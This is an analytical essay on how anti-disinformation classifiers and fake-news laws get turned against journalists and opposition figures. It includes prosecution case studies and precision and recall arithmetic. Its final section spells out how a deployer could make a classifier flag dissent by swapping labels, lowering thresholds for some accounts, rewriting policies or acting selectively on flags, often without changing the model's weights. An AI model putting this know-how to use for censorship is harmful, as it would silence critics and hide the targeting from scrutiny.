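# Repurposing of anti-disinformation classifiers for political censorship

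## What are anti-disinformation classifiers, and what counts as repurposing them?

A classifier is a model that assigns content to a category, usually by giving it a score, as a spam filter does with email. An anti-disinformation classifier scores online content for how likely it is to be false or misleading. Social media platforms, governments, charities and private vendors all run them.

Misinformation is false or misleading content, and disinformation is misinformation spread with intent to deceive. Lange and Lechterman point out in *Combating disinformation with AI* that observers have little access to a speaker's mental state and often have to rely on unreliable proxies for it. In practice, despite their name, anti-disinformation classifiers mostly look for falsehood, or for something that tends to accompany it, and any judgment of intent is left to a human or not made at all. This gap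 matters most when people are punished for what they post. Unlike a public correction, a penalty requires some account of why the person posted the false claim, because many people share false claims innocently.

### One post through the pipeline

Suppose someone in Kenya posts a photograph on Facebook with a caption saying that the electoral commission has moved polling day. Meta, which owns Facebook, can easily collect the post because it already holds the data. A ministry monitoring Facebook from outside would have to scrape the page or pay someone for the data.

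Next, the system scores the post. Outside the United States, Meta's *How fact-checking works* lists signals that include how people respond to a post, whether they flag it as false, and whether the comments express disbelief. These signals describe the audience more than the claim, so an organised group of doubters could presumably raise the score of a true post. The system flags any post that scores at or above a set threshold. Meta may show a flagged post lower in people's feeds before anyone has checked it.

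The next step is human review. In Meta's programme, outside fact-checkers examine suspected falsehoods. They may call sources, consult public data or authenticate a picture before choosing a rating: False, Altered, Partly False, Missing Context, Satire or True. If they rate our post False, Meta attaches a notice, sharply reduces its distribution and refuses it as an advertisement. Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* states that an account that keeps posting such material faces 90 days of restrictions, and that the company does not remove content merely because fact-checkers rated it. Meta removes content for breaking the platform's other rules.

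Under Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, people still write policy, make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, and handle the last step in the pipeline, referral to the police. Meta is moving much of the remaining work to machines, and plans "AI-first enforcement" wherever new systems consistently outperform the old ones in its tests. In *The Role of AI in the Battle Against Disinformation*, Juršėnas, Karlauskas and colleagues (2022) thought AI was fit only for a supporting role, sifting material for human analysts.

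The model that scores a post is separate from the system that acts on the score. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a system that takes the model's prediction and determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a reviewer. This matters for repurposing because the same score could lead to a warning label under one deployer (the body that runs a classifier and decides what follows from a flag) and to a police visit under another.

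### Thresholds, precision and recall

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a paper from Meta, give the scoring step a compact form. For a piece of content *C* and a written policy *P*, a model estimates the probability that *C* violates *P*, and the system flags the content if

Pr(*C* violates *P*) ≥ τ

where τ is the threshold. Engineers choose τ by running the model on examples that already carry labels. A label is the verdict attached to an example, such as "false", from which a classifier learns or against which engineers test it.

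Precision and recall measure how well a given threshold works. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the category, and recall is the share of items in the category that get flagged. Raising the threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall. The table uses invented figures for one classifier applied to a million posts, of which 1,000 are false.

| Threshold | False posts flagged | Other posts flagged | Precision | Recall |
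|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 950 | 9,990 | 9% | 95% |
| Middle | 900 | 999 | 47% | 90% |
| High | 600 | 100 | 86% | 60% |

At the middle setting, the classifier wrongly flags only one in a thousand of the posts that are not false, yet more than half of its flags are wrong. There are 999 such posts for every false one, so even this low error rate produces more wrong flags than correct ones. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) work through the same arithmetic for the image-sharing platform Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, and so tune their system mainly to avoid false positives.

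Headline accuracy figures don't show this problem. Grub and Humprecht (2025), in *Defining the Role(s) of AI in Disinformation Research*, reviewed 123 studies and found average test accuracy of about 0.90 for two of the most common model types. They warn that the averages are only a broad indication and that few studies tested their models on outside data or in real use. A detector that is right 90% of the time on both false and sound posts would catch 900 false posts in the million above, but it would also flag 99,900 sound ones.

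### The main kinds of detector

The crudest detector is a keyword list. It costs little and anyone can inspect it, but it cannot distinguish a rumour from an article debunking that rumour.

Software that matches against known items computes how closely a new post resembles stored content that someone has already judged, and acts on near copies. It does this well at enormous volume, but Meta illustrates its weakness with three versions of a health headline. The first is misleading. The second is a screenshot of the first with a menu bar on top, so it should match. The third looks almost the same, but two changed words make the headline accurate, so it should not match.

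A trained text classifier learns from many labelled examples. Software turns each text into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning, and training adjusts the model until its scores reproduce the labels. Most of the detection models in Grub and Humprecht's review are of this learning-based type. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) describes a test that gave a basic model only the 40 most frequent words in each dataset. The test flagged six datasets of claims and six of longer passages because those words predicted the verdict too well. A classifier trained on such data can score well without assessing whether a text is true. If the false examples happened to mention one politician often, the classifier would treat that politician's name as evidence of falsehood.

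Claim matching compares a post with published fact-checks by meaning instead of wording. *SemEval-2025 Task 7* (Peng, Moro and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest on this step. The core data was 205,751 claims from the work of 142 fact-checking organisations, and a system succeeded if it placed a relevant claim among its top ten suggestions for a post. One pair matches a German post, which argues that a turnout below 50% would void an "occupier statute", with the fact-checked claim that Germany is an occupied country, although the two share almost no words. Such matches are very useful to fact-checkers, whom the contest was meant to help. But a system that automatically applied the claim's verdict to the post would be marking as false a sentence nobody had checked. Meta generally doesn't do this. It puts notices on identical or nearly identical copies, because a small change in phrasing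 can make a false claim true.

The newest classifiers are large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The operator gives the model the post and instructions, and asks for a verdict, often with a reason. Some of these models are policy-steerable classifiers, which judge each item by a written policy supplied with it. *Case as Judge* (2026) observes that the criteria can therefore change without a new training dataset. The example prompt in Liu and colleagues' paper also has slots for the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts, which the model can use when it scores the post.

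### Why "false" is harder than "violent"

Classifying violent or sexual content is hard, but most of the information needed is in the content itself. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes OpenAI's moderation model, which covers sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment but has no category for falsehood. Context still complicates the task, since a threat in a novel is not a real threat, but two people with the same instructions can usually agree on how to classify an item.

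The sentence "the minister resigned this morning" reads the same whether or not the minister resigned, so a classifier cannot learn from the text alone whether it is true. Meta similarly acknowledges in its *Misinformation* policy that, although it can specify what graphic violence it prohibits, it cannot write a comprehensive list of prohibited falsehoods, since "what is true one minute may not be true the next minute". Checking a claim against a database of established facts can help, but Juršėnas and colleagues note that a newly invented event may contradict nothing in the database.

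The system therefore relies on someone else's verdict, usually a fact-checker's. Under Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, the company defines the ratings, fact-checkers apply them, and Meta does not change the result. These verdicts still need interpretation before a machine can use them. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) reports an experiment that used a cut-off to turn the graded ratings of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, into yes-or-no labels. With the cut-off at 0, no claim counted as misinformation, and at 6, every claim did. The output of the researchers' seven models matched the labels best at 4, which is a sensible reason to choose 4 but has no bearing on where misinformation begins.

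Fact-checkers are slow, and a new post has no verdict when a platform first decides whom to show it to. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of the platform X, avoids this problem by labelling posts according to the reputation of the websites they link to, using one list of low-credibility sites and another of mainstream outlets. The method labelled only about 2.2% of the records in the study's data. It is a reasonable way to study how material spreads, but it also labels accurate stories as low-credibility when they appear on badly rated sites.

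Other users can also supply the verdict. Meta has been replacing fact-checkers in the United States with Community Notes, a system in which users add context to misleading posts, and in September 2026 it began testing the notes in 16 Latin American countries. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that the company hopes to end its fact-checking programme there but has not set a date. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected that the notes often rely on fact-checks.

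Disinformation classifiers are therefore unusually easy to repurpose. Engineers measure precision and recall against the labels, so a classifier trained on a ministry's verdicts could score as well in testing as one trained on independent fact-checkers' verdicts. The scores would show how closely the classifier reproduced its labels, but someone would still have to check who supplied them.

### Four things people call repurposing

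Repurposing, as the word is used here, means using a law, unit, tool or model against speech outside the aim for which it was publicly justified. Public argument tends to run four different situations together:

- A law reaches beyond its stated aim, as it would if a prosecutor charged a reporter over an accurate hospital story under an act passed to stop health hoaxes.
- A monitoring unit's remit widens. Campaigners make this accusation against the UK's Counter Disinformation Unit, whose pandemic-era work, they say, spread from falsehoods to ordinary critics of policy.
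- A tool goes to a new kind of customer, as when a firm that built a rumour detector for newsrooms licenses it to an interior ministry.
- A state builds a censorship system as such and lists "fakes" among its targets, as with Russia's Vepr.

A system built for censorship is not, strictly speaking, repurposed, because it does what its builders wanted. Such systems are still relevant here because officials describe them in the language of counter-disinformation, and because people often mistakenly cite them as proof that ordinary classifiers have been repurposed.

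The evidence is uneven across the four. Misuse of laws is the easiest to document because prosecutions produce charges and judgments that outsiders can read. Monitoring units keep internal files, which become public piecemeal through disclosure. Knowledge of purpose-built systems comes largely from leaks, and a leaked design document may describe something that operators never switched on. Tool sales probably leave the least evidence, since a contract can show who bought the software but seldom which labels the buyer loaded or where it set the threshold.

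Many bad outcomes involve no repurposing. An early version of OpenAI's moderation model scored the phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. Markov and colleagues traced the fault to skewed training data and reduced it by adding examples. This was an honest error, because nobody chose the target and the deployer tried to fix the mistake after finding it. But errors can also give cover to deliberate censorship. At the middle threshold in the table, 999 sound posts are waiting for a reviewer. If the reviewer promptly clears the government's supporters but leaves its opponents flagged, that is political censorship, even though the model is unchanged.

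A lawful removal isn't repurposing just because someone dislikes it. If an opposition politician posts a fabricated quotation and loses reach under a published rule that applies equally to the governing party, the system is still serving its stated aim, even if the politician is furious or the rule is a bad one. Legality doesn't settle the question, though. If a government promoted a broadly worded statute to the public as a defence against foreign bots, an order against a critic under that statute counts as repurposing even if a court upholds it. The definition is hardest to apply when the stated aim was vague from the start. Almost anything fits a mandate to counter "harmful narratives", so the pattern of who gets flagged is better evidence than the wording of the mandate.

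## How have fake-news laws been used against journalists and opposition?

Fake-news laws punish the spread of false information or require its correction or removal. Few countries had them before 2016. In a 2023 study for the Center for International Media Assistance (CIMA), Gabrielle Lim and Samantha Bradshaw reviewed databases, news articles and bills covering 178 countries and territories. They found that 78 countries had adopted 105 laws against false or misleading information between 2011 and 2022. Governments adopted only 14 of these laws from 2011 to 2015, but 36 in 2020 alone, as Covid-19 spread.

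That leaves 91 laws from 2016 to 2022. *Repression by Legal Means* (2024), from the German Institute for Global and Area Studies, also gives a total of 91, citing the democracy research project V-Dem, but says the laws were enacted or amended from 2019 to 2023. Those dates are probably a mistake, because the University of Gothenburg's *The world is becoming increasingly authoritarian but there is hope* describes a V-Dem database that ended in 2022.

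Not all of the 105 laws are bad. Lim and Bradshaw included any law they found by searching for terms such as "fake news" and "disinformation", so the list contains both Russia's wartime censorship laws and a 2016 American act on countering foreign propaganda. The total also omits countries that rely on older laws, such as Iran, which often prosecutes journalists for misinformation under defamation laws. The Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI, 2024) examined the wording of 32 fake-news laws and concluded that the language did little to protect fact-based news and in many cases gave governments an opening to control the press.

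### Counting the cases

The largest collection of individual cases comes from three GIGA researchers and their partner organisations in Bangladesh, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand. Their article *Fighting the weaponisation of anti-fake news laws*, published in Development and Cooperation, reports at least 239 uses of fake-news laws against critics in those countries between 2018 and 2024.

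GIGA's *Anti-Fake News Lawfare Online Tracker* counts cases in which a government actor used a measure against fake news to target a journalist, academic or activist who had criticised or opposed the government. The team relied on interviews, which it checked against media and legal reports. "Government actors" include ruling parties, the armed forces and their proxies. The measures include cyber libel in the Philippines and sections of India's 1860 penal code, because every government in the group except Malaysia's had attached fake-news charges to older laws.

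The database leaves out opposition politicians and ordinary users unless they are also journalists, academics or activists. It also leaves out anyone prosecuted for a real hoax. So the 239 cases are good evidence that abuse is common in these countries, but they don't show what share of all fake-news prosecutions is abusive, and nobody seems to know the total number of prosecutions.

The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) counts only the journalists in jail for their work on 1 December each year. Its most recent separate total for false-news charges appears to be for 2022, when CIMA says 39 journalists were jailed on such charges, nearly a tenth of all journalists then in prison. CPJ's *2025 journalist jailings remain stubbornly high; harsh prison conditions pervasive* reports 330 journalists in jail in December 2025, 61% of them on "anti-state" charges such as terrorism, but gives no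 separate figure for false news.

Using CPJ's data, CIMA also found that 22 journalists were imprisoned on such charges between 2011 and 2015, and 225 between 2016 and 2022. The rise is steep even if these totals are sums of yearly counts, which would include a reporter jailed for three years three times.

A count taken on one day misses everyone whom police arrested and released earlier in the year, as well as people convicted in their absence. CPJ reported that in July 2025 a Tunisian court sentenced Ramla Dahmani in absentia to two years on false-news charges. She had been campaigning for the release of her sister Sonia, a lawyer and commentator already in prison for the same offence.

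### How a charge works

In the six countries GIGA studied, the laws define "fake news" so loosely that agencies can decide what it covers. During the pandemic, agencies stretched the term to include criticism and exposés of the government. Ang and Maheshwari found in *Disease or Dissent?* that several laws in South and Southeast Asia define false information in terms of the state's interests. Accuracy is a weak defence under such laws, since a true report can hurt a government as much as a false one.

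In an ordinary libel case, a judge hears both sides before deciding whether a statement is false. Fake-news laws often let an official decide before a judge does, and that official may belong to the body that the statement embarrassed.

Intent is hard to prove, so this requirement should also limit charges. But GIGA found that agencies could charge a person simply by declaring that the accused was "knowingly" spreading fake news to cause harm.

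Prosecutors also tend to add more serious accusations. They treat the false statement as a threat to public order, national security, communal harmony or friendly relations with other countries, which lets them bring a charge without waiting for harm to occur. In Thailand, they often combine the Computer-Related Crime Act with Article 112 of the criminal code, which bans insulting the monarchy, to raise the possible sentence. Philippine prosecutors add traditional libel to cyber libel.

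Fake-news laws can also bypass protections that journalists already have. Niger abolished prison sentences for media offences in 2010 but brought them back in June 2024 by amending its cybercrime law instead of its press law, according to Reporters Without Borders' *National Security as a Weapon Against Journalism* (2026). The amended law sets a prison sentence of two to five years for spreading information likely to disturb public order. Since September 2025, the authorities have used it against seven journalists.

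Fake-news cases are also easy to start. GIGA points out that they follow the model of defamation, in which the offended person files the complaint, whereas police normally bring the first charge under a law such as one on public assembly. Politicians have taken advantage of this. Two Indonesian activists, Haris Azhar and Fatia Maulidiyanti, made a YouTube video about business interests in gold mining in Papua, including those of a senior minister, Luhut Binsar Pandjaitan. His complaint led to a trial, and the court eventually acquitted them both.

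### Six laws in use

Bangladesh's Digital Security Act of 2018 let police keep a suspect in jail until they submitted their investigation report, for up to 60 days and then 15 more. In May 2020 the authorities charged Mushtaq Ahmed, a well-known writer, over posts criticising the government's response to Covid-19, accusing him of spreading rumours and tarnishing the image of the country's founding father. He applied for bail six times and never got it. He died in prison in February 2021, after nine months in detention. The authorities said the cause was a heart attack, while peers interviewed by GIGA pointed to the dire prison conditions.

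Bangladesh has since replaced the act with a Cyber Security Act, which still allows searches and arrests without a warrant. CPJ's *In record year, China, Israel, and Myanmar are world’s leading jailers* reports that after protests ousted Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina in August 2024, criminal investigators pursued dozens of journalists whose reporting had seemed favourable to her. CPJ doesn't describe these as false-news cases, but they suggest that powers over the press tend to remain in use after the government that created them has gone.

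Russia's pandemic law of 2020 made it a crime to spread knowingly false information "disguised as truthful" about threats to people's lives and safety. The journalist Aleksandr Pichugin was fined under it for a Telegram post that blamed an Orthodox church for superspreader events. In March 2022, days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, parliament added Article 207.3 to the criminal code. It punishes spreading knowingly false information about the armed forces with up to 15 years in prison where the consequences are grave. Later amendments extended it to other state bodies, including embassies and the Russian Guard. Courts have generally treated the Defence Ministry's account as true and judged statements against it. In July 2022 a Moscow court sentenced Alexei Gorinov, a local councillor, to seven years in prison for objecting at a council meeting to holding a children's drawing contest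 while children were dying in Ukraine.

The 2022 offence is closer to a purpose-built censorship system than to a repurposed law, because parliament wrote it for speech about the war and prosecutors use it on that speech. If any repurposing happened, it happened earlier, when legislators adapted wording drafted for a health emergency to cover the army.

Turkey's disinformation offence, Article 217/A of its penal code, dates from October 2022 and carries one to three years in prison. On paper it is narrower than most. The statement must be false, must concern security, public order or public health, and must be liable to disturb the peace, and the speaker's sole motive must be to create anxiety, fear or panic. A prosecutor who applied all these conditions faithfully would rarely charge a studio guest for giving an opinion. But in September 2025, CPJ reported that prosecutors had charged five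 broadcast journalists and opened investigations into three more over comments on three political debate shows. They accused the eight of either spreading false information or insulting the president, which is a separate offence. None of the cases had reached a verdict by then, but the accusations alone could make broadcasters more cautious about which guests they book.

Pakistan amended its cybercrime law, the Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act, in January 2025. The Senate's text made the "intentional" spread of "false news" punishable by up to three years in prison, a fine of up to 2 million rupees (about $7,100), or both. RSF notes that the amendments also created a government-controlled regulator, left "false" undefined, and allowed arrest without a warrant. Anyone can file a complaint, even if the content does not affect them.

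By July 2026, RSF knew of at least nine news professionals whom the authorities had wrongly prosecuted under the act. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan media freedoms face sharp decline* (2026) reports that Freedom Network, a Pakistani press-freedom group, counted 58 legal cases against journalists between April 2025 and March 2026, most of them invoking the act. Freedom Network counts legal cases of all kinds, so the two figures can both be right. The group also highlights the convictions of two human rights lawyers, Imaan Mazari and Hadi Ali Chattha, whom a count limited to the press would miss.

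Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act of 2019 lets any minister declare a statement false and order a correction, and a court considers whether it was false only afterwards. The usual result is a government notice attached to the post. Ministers can also require a platform to show the correction to everyone who may have seen the original. The government has said that the act isn't meant for opinion, criticism, satire or parody, but CIMA describes an order requiring an opposition politician to add the government's rebuttal to his comment questioning how the country governs its sovereign wealth funds.

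This correction order was far milder than imprisonment, and readers could still see what the politician had written. It resembles the notices that Meta attaches after a fact-check, but here a minister in the governing party ruled on a criticism of how the state manages its money, and the critic had to go to court to challenge the ruling.

Malaysia passed its Anti-Fake News Act in April 2018, a month before a general election. Police soon used it to investigate Mahathir Mohamad, the opposition's candidate for prime minister, for claiming that someone had sabotaged his plane. Opposition politicians, independent media and rights groups campaigned against the act, calling it a way to hide government corruption. The opposition won the election, and Parliament repealed the law in 2019.

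Lim and Bradshaw treat this as one of very few successful repeals, and they doubt that appeals to free speech alone would have achieved it. The repeal was partly undone in 2021, when a different Malaysian government issued an emergency ordinance on false information that let police arrest people without a warrant and freed officials from liability. Older offences, including one in the Communications and Multimedia Act of 1998, had also remained available to prosecutors, who still use them often.

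### Punishment before a verdict

GIGA's researchers think that most of the cases against journalists and activists in their database would not hold up in court. In these countries, however, a weak case can be effective even without a conviction.

Legal expenses are part of the burden on defendants. Walden Bello, a Philippine academic and activist, faced two counts of cyber libel for criticising an aide to Vice President Sara Duterte, and estimated that taking the case as far as the Supreme Court would cost him about $40,000. Thai activists who had free lawyers still spent between $10,000 and $15,000 on expenses such as bail and travel over four to five years of proceedings. Complainants often file in distant places, which raises the cost.

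Defending a case also takes time. A Thai environmental activist who posted about his own protest against a local policy was charged and had to go to court once a month for five years. Small news sites in Bangladesh, India and Thailand moved staff from reporting to legal defence. Some people were also detained, including Prashant Kanojia, an Indian journalist, and Ruma Sarkar, a Bangladeshi academic, who were each held for about a month before getting bail.

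GIGA reports that many targets censored themselves or withdrew from advocacy, and that a few journalists left their jobs partly because of the threats. Freedom Network's director, Iqbal Khattak, likewise told Pakistani newspapers that the cybercrime law forces journalists to censor themselves. Judges may also bar the accused from posting online during a trial.

This testimony comes from people close to the problem and is believable, but it isn't a measurement. GIGA mostly interviewed people the authorities had already targeted, so its sample wouldn't include a reporter who read about their cases and quietly dropped a story. That kind of self-censorship would matter most, and Lim and Bradshaw concede that even a complete record of arrests and verdicts wouldn't necessarily capture it.

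### From monitoring to prosecution

In most of the cases above, police went looking for a post after an official took offence or a government supporter complained, so they didn't need a classifier to find it. CIMA describes arrest as a "nontechnical route" to controlling information for governments that can't remove content themselves.

Complaints are a slow way to find critics, and some governments have added monitoring teams. Thailand's digital ministry opened an Anti-Fake News Centre in November 2019. Its staff collect suspicious posts from social media, ask the relevant state agency whether each claim is true, publish the answer, and can refer posts to the police for possible charges under the Computer-Related Crime Act. This process is weak because the agency consulted may be the one the post accuses. If a post alleges that a ministry bungled its vaccine orders, that ministry may supply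 the verdict, which serves the same role as the labels in the earlier discussion of classifiers.

Asking the health ministry whether garlic cures a virus is sensible, so the design isn't corrupt in itself, and a centre that referred only dangerous hoaxes could be useful. The documented Thai cases against activists don't show how many began with a referral from the centre and how many with a private complaint.

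India's government planned its own unit to fact-check online content, but the Supreme Court halted it in March 2024. In Pakistan, Freedom Network found that official efforts against disinformation often come with more surveillance and selective enforcement. Dawn (2026) quotes the group's complaint that regulators monitor online content using vague definitions of "fabricated news".

### The case for these laws

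Governments can point to real harms. In India in 2018, rumours about child kidnappers, many spread on WhatsApp, led mobs to kill people. During the brief war between India and Pakistan in May 2025, doctored images and recycled footage spread widely across media in Pakistan. Denmark acted against foreign interference in 2019 with an amendment that provides up to 12 years in prison for spreading disinformation that helps a foreign state influence public opinion. Even GIGA's researchers, who are critical of these laws, agree that fake news needs some regulation.

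If the laws mainly served these aims, we would expect most defendants to be people who spread dangerous hoaxes, and some are. Moroccan police arrested a dozen people for misinformation about Covid-19, including some who had claimed that the disease did not exist. Police around the world arrested more than 300 people over such claims, according to research that CIMA cites, and nobody has determined which of all those arrests were justified. Press-freedom groups collect cases of abuse, so their files seldom include hoaxers whose convictions nobody contests.

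Even so, the cases we have fit the official aims badly. Venezuela jailed a reporter and a camera operator in April 2025 on charges of "inciting hatred" and "publishing false news" after they covered rising crime. Senegal detained the commentator Bachir Fofana over remarks about who had won a contract to supply vehicles. Mushtaq Ahmed's case did not involve selling a fake cure. Some of these people may have got a fact wrong, but reporters ordinarily cover crime and public contracts, and none of these cases looks much like a riot, a health scare or a foreign plot.

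Uneven enforcement is even stronger evidence. In Development and Cooperation, the GIGA team reports that governments in the six countries often shielded their supporters from accusations of disinformation while critics faced harsh penalties. An honest campaign against falsehood would penalize some supporters as well as critics. The 239 cases contain only critics, so the claim about shielding supporters presumably comes from the team's interviews and news analysis. A direct comparison of similar false posts by supporters and opponents would be more convincing.

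Fake-news laws don't have the same results in every country. Cho (2025), in *Illiberal responses to “fake news” in Southeast Asia*, argues that even undemocratic states respond differently, depending on the nature of their public sphere. That seems right, at least for the countries covered here. A Singaporean politician and a Bangladeshi writer both criticised their governments, but the politician had a rebuttal attached to his post, while the writer died in jail. The wording of the laws can explain some of that difference, but police powers, bail and the independence of judges probably explain more.

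South Korea is a useful test because it is a democracy with competitive elections and working courts. In December 2025 its National Assembly amended the information network law to let courts award damages of up to five times the proven loss against news organisations and large YouTube channels that spread false or manipulated information to cause harm or make a profit. The media regulator can also fine those who repeatedly distribute material that courts have found false. The governing Democratic Party said disinformation was damaging democracy by feeding division and hatred. The main conservative opposition boycotted the vote, and journalists' groups objected that the wording was vague and would discourage critical reporting on politicians and big companies.

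The Korean law avoids several of the faults described above. A judge decides what is false, the plaintiff has to show a bad motive, and the new penalties are financial. But defendants can face legal costs like Walden Bello's even if they win, and a wealthy plaintiff could impose them in Seoul as well as in Manila. If ministers and large companies bring most of the cases, the journalists' groups will have been right, even if the courts dismiss many of them.

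## How does a detector of false claims become a detector of dissent?

Most of the prosecutions described above began with a complaint or an offended official. A classifier could find the same posts without either, and a deployer can often redirect an existing classifier to this use without altering the model. This works because a trained classifier predicts what the people who labelled its examples would have called false, rather than measuring falsehood itself.

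### What a classifier learns from its labels

A labeller L, which could be a fact-checking organisation or a ministry's press office, gives each post *x* a label *Y*, which is 1 if L calls the post false and 0 otherwise. The variable *T* is 1 if the post is actually false and 0 otherwise. The model must give each post a score *s*(*x*) between 0 and 1.

Training adjusts the model to make a penalty as small as possible, averaged over all the labelled posts. The usual penalty is

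−[*Y* log *s*(*x*) + (1 − *Y*) log(1 − *s*(*x*))]

When L has called a post false, the penalty shrinks as the score rises towards 1. When L has passed it, the penalty shrinks as the score falls towards 0. Suppose L labelled 1,000 posts that look alike to the model and called 700 of them false. One score has to serve for all 1,000, and the score with the lowest average penalty is 0.7. Given enough examples and a flexible enough model, training therefore pushes the score towards

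*s*(*x*) = Pr(*Y* = 1 | *x*)

which is the probability that L would call the post false, given what is in it. *T* appears nowhere in the penalty. The score approaches the probability that the post is false only to the extent that L's labels follow the truth.

A second line separates the truth from the labeller:

Pr(*Y* = 1 | *x*) = *a*(*x*) · *t*(*x*) + *b*(*x*) · [1 − *t*(*x*)]

Here *t*(*x*) is the probability that a post like *x* is false. The labeller L calls such a post false with probability *a*(*x*) if it is false and *b*(*x*) if it isn't. For a perfect labeller, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the score equals *t*(*x*).

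Suppose a post accuses a ministry of overpaying for ambulances, and one in ten such accusations is false. A careful fact-checker rejects 95% of the false accusations and 2% of the true ones, so a model trained on the fact-checker's labels should give the post a score of about 0.11. The ministry's press office also rejects 95% of the false accusations, but it rejects 60% of the true ones, so a model trained on its labels should give the same post about 0.64. With a threshold of 0.5, only the second model flags the post. Both models are working correctly and could run on identical software.

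The value of *b* can vary with the subject. A press office may be honest about whether garlic cures a virus and dishonest only about its own contracts. A classifier trained on its labels would be a decent hoax detector most of the time, and an average accuracy figure would hide its errors on claims about those contracts.

In the traditional approach to training classifiers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), "the classifier never actually sees the safety policy". It infers a policy from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common.

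Quality control doesn't solve this, because it mostly makes labels consistent with the wishes of whoever runs it. At OpenAI, Markov and colleagues had auditors relabel samples and graded the annotators against the auditors' answers. They also trained models on separate halves of the data and used each to look for mistakes in the other half. These methods are sensible for an honest team, but in our ministry they would single out the one annotator who kept approving true stories about ambulances.

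### Four points of control

A deployer who wants a classifier to catch criticism can change the labels, the threshold, the written policy or the action that follows a flag.

| What the deployer changes | Main cost | Skill | Access | Does the model change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, then fine-tuning | Weeks of labelling and training | Machine-learning engineering | The model's weights, or a service that fine-tunes it | Yes |
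| Threshold | Almost none | Editing a setting | The system that acts on scores | No |
| Written policy | Drafting and testing | Clear writing | The model's instructions | No |
| Action after a flag | Staff to carry it out | None in computing | The list of flags, and authority to act | No |

Fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on new examples, is the most laborious method. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) estimates that a policy change requiring retraining takes several weeks, mostly to gather and label data and then run the training. The training itself has become cheaper. Engineers now often use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Shieldstral* (2026), a paper on a small classifier from the French company Mistral, reports no significant difference in accuracy between LoRA and retraining every weight. Labelling is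 therefore probably the larger expense, but a ministry that has kept records of the posts it ordered platforms to remove may already have thousands of labelled examples.

Some newer systems can adopt new labels without retraining. *Case as Judge* describes a system that finds past cases similar to a new post and classifies the post by a vote among their labels. The researchers tested it on 50,000 notes, 10,000 of which received different labels after a policy change. They switched policies by editing the library of cases, without changing the underlying models. A deployer with such a system could mark a few hundred old opposition posts as violations and get the effect of fine-tuning the same afternoon.

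Changing a threshold takes less effort than any of this. In the sample code that accompanies Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, the threshold is a single number that the user can change from its default of 0.5. Outsiders would struggle to notice the change. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's moderation service, which publishes its categories and returns scores but lets users choose the cut-off. A lower threshold flags more posts from everyone, so on its own it is a poor way to single out critics. But a deployer can set one threshold for accounts that praise the government and a lower one for the rest.

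A new written policy only works on a model that takes a policy as input, which older classifiers don't. Where it works, it is the most precise of the low-effort controls, because the deployer can name the target in a sentence.

Changing what happens after a classifier flags content requires no change to the software. OpenAI leaves it to developers to decide "how, if at all," to use its model's conclusions. Replacing a warning label with a police visit requires only authority, which small vendors usually lack but governments have.

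Of the four changes, only fine-tuning alters the model's weights, so an inspector who compared the weights before and after would find no trace of the other three. A customer who rents a classifier over the internet without seeing its weights can still set the threshold and choose the action, and can often write the policy too.

### How wrong flags become a choice of targets

Even an unaltered classifier with honest labels gives its deployer a lot of discretion, because wrong flags can outnumber correct ones. Suppose a country's users write 100 million posts, of which 0.1%, or 100,000, are false. A classifier with 90% recall flags 90,000 of them. If it also flags 1% of the other 99.9 million posts, it adds 999,000 wrong flags, so about 8% of the 1,089,000 flags are correct.

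Now suppose a government unit has the staff to pursue 10,000 posts, and opposition supporters write 5% of all posts. If the classifier makes mistakes at the same rate for everyone, it has wrongly flagged 49,950 sound posts by opposition supporters, almost five times as many as the unit can pursue. A random draw of 10,000 flags would include about 460 of them. But if the unit searches the flags for opposition accounts, all 10,000 posts it pursues could be sound posts by the government's critics. It could then truthfully say that an automated system flagged every post it acted on and applied the same standard to everyone in the country.

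This surplus of wrong flags depends heavily on the threshold. The table uses the same 100 million posts and adds two invented settings. The higher threshold has a recall of 60% and wrongly flags 0.01% of sound posts, while the lower one has a recall of 97% and wrongly flags 5%.

| Threshold | False posts flagged | Sound posts flagged | Precision | Sound opposition posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
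| Higher | 60,000 | 9,990 | 86% | about 500 |
| Original | 90,000 | 999,000 | 8% | 49,950 |
| Lower | 97,000 | 4,995,000 | 2% | 249,750 |

Compared with the original threshold, the lower one flags 7,000 more false posts and almost four million more accurate ones. An official could defend the change as tougher on disinformation, and would be right judging by recall alone. The higher threshold eliminates nearly all the wrongly flagged posts but misses 40% of the false ones, which is a serious drawback if some of those are dangerous.

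The equal error rate is a generous assumption. If angry posts are worded like hoaxes, and critics of the government write more angry posts, the classifier will wrongly flag critics more often, even if no one intends it to.

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, show the same arithmetic on real posts from the social network Bluesky. They labelled 1,000 random posts by hand and judged 2.7% of them unsafe under Bluesky's rules, which cover content such as pornography and threats. Google's open model Gemma 4, given the full rules, had a precision of 42% on these posts. With the same rules, its precision was 87% on another set, which Bluesky had already moderated and where most posts were unsafe. Shieldstral did much worse on the random posts, flagging 34% of them with a precision of only 7%. Fewer than 30 of the random posts were unsafe, so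 all these figures are rough, but the gap between Gemma's two results is too wide to be due to chance in sampling.

A government doesn't need a classifier to go after a famous opponent, whose page it can just open. The software matters for the thousands of less prominent people no official had heard of before it listed them.
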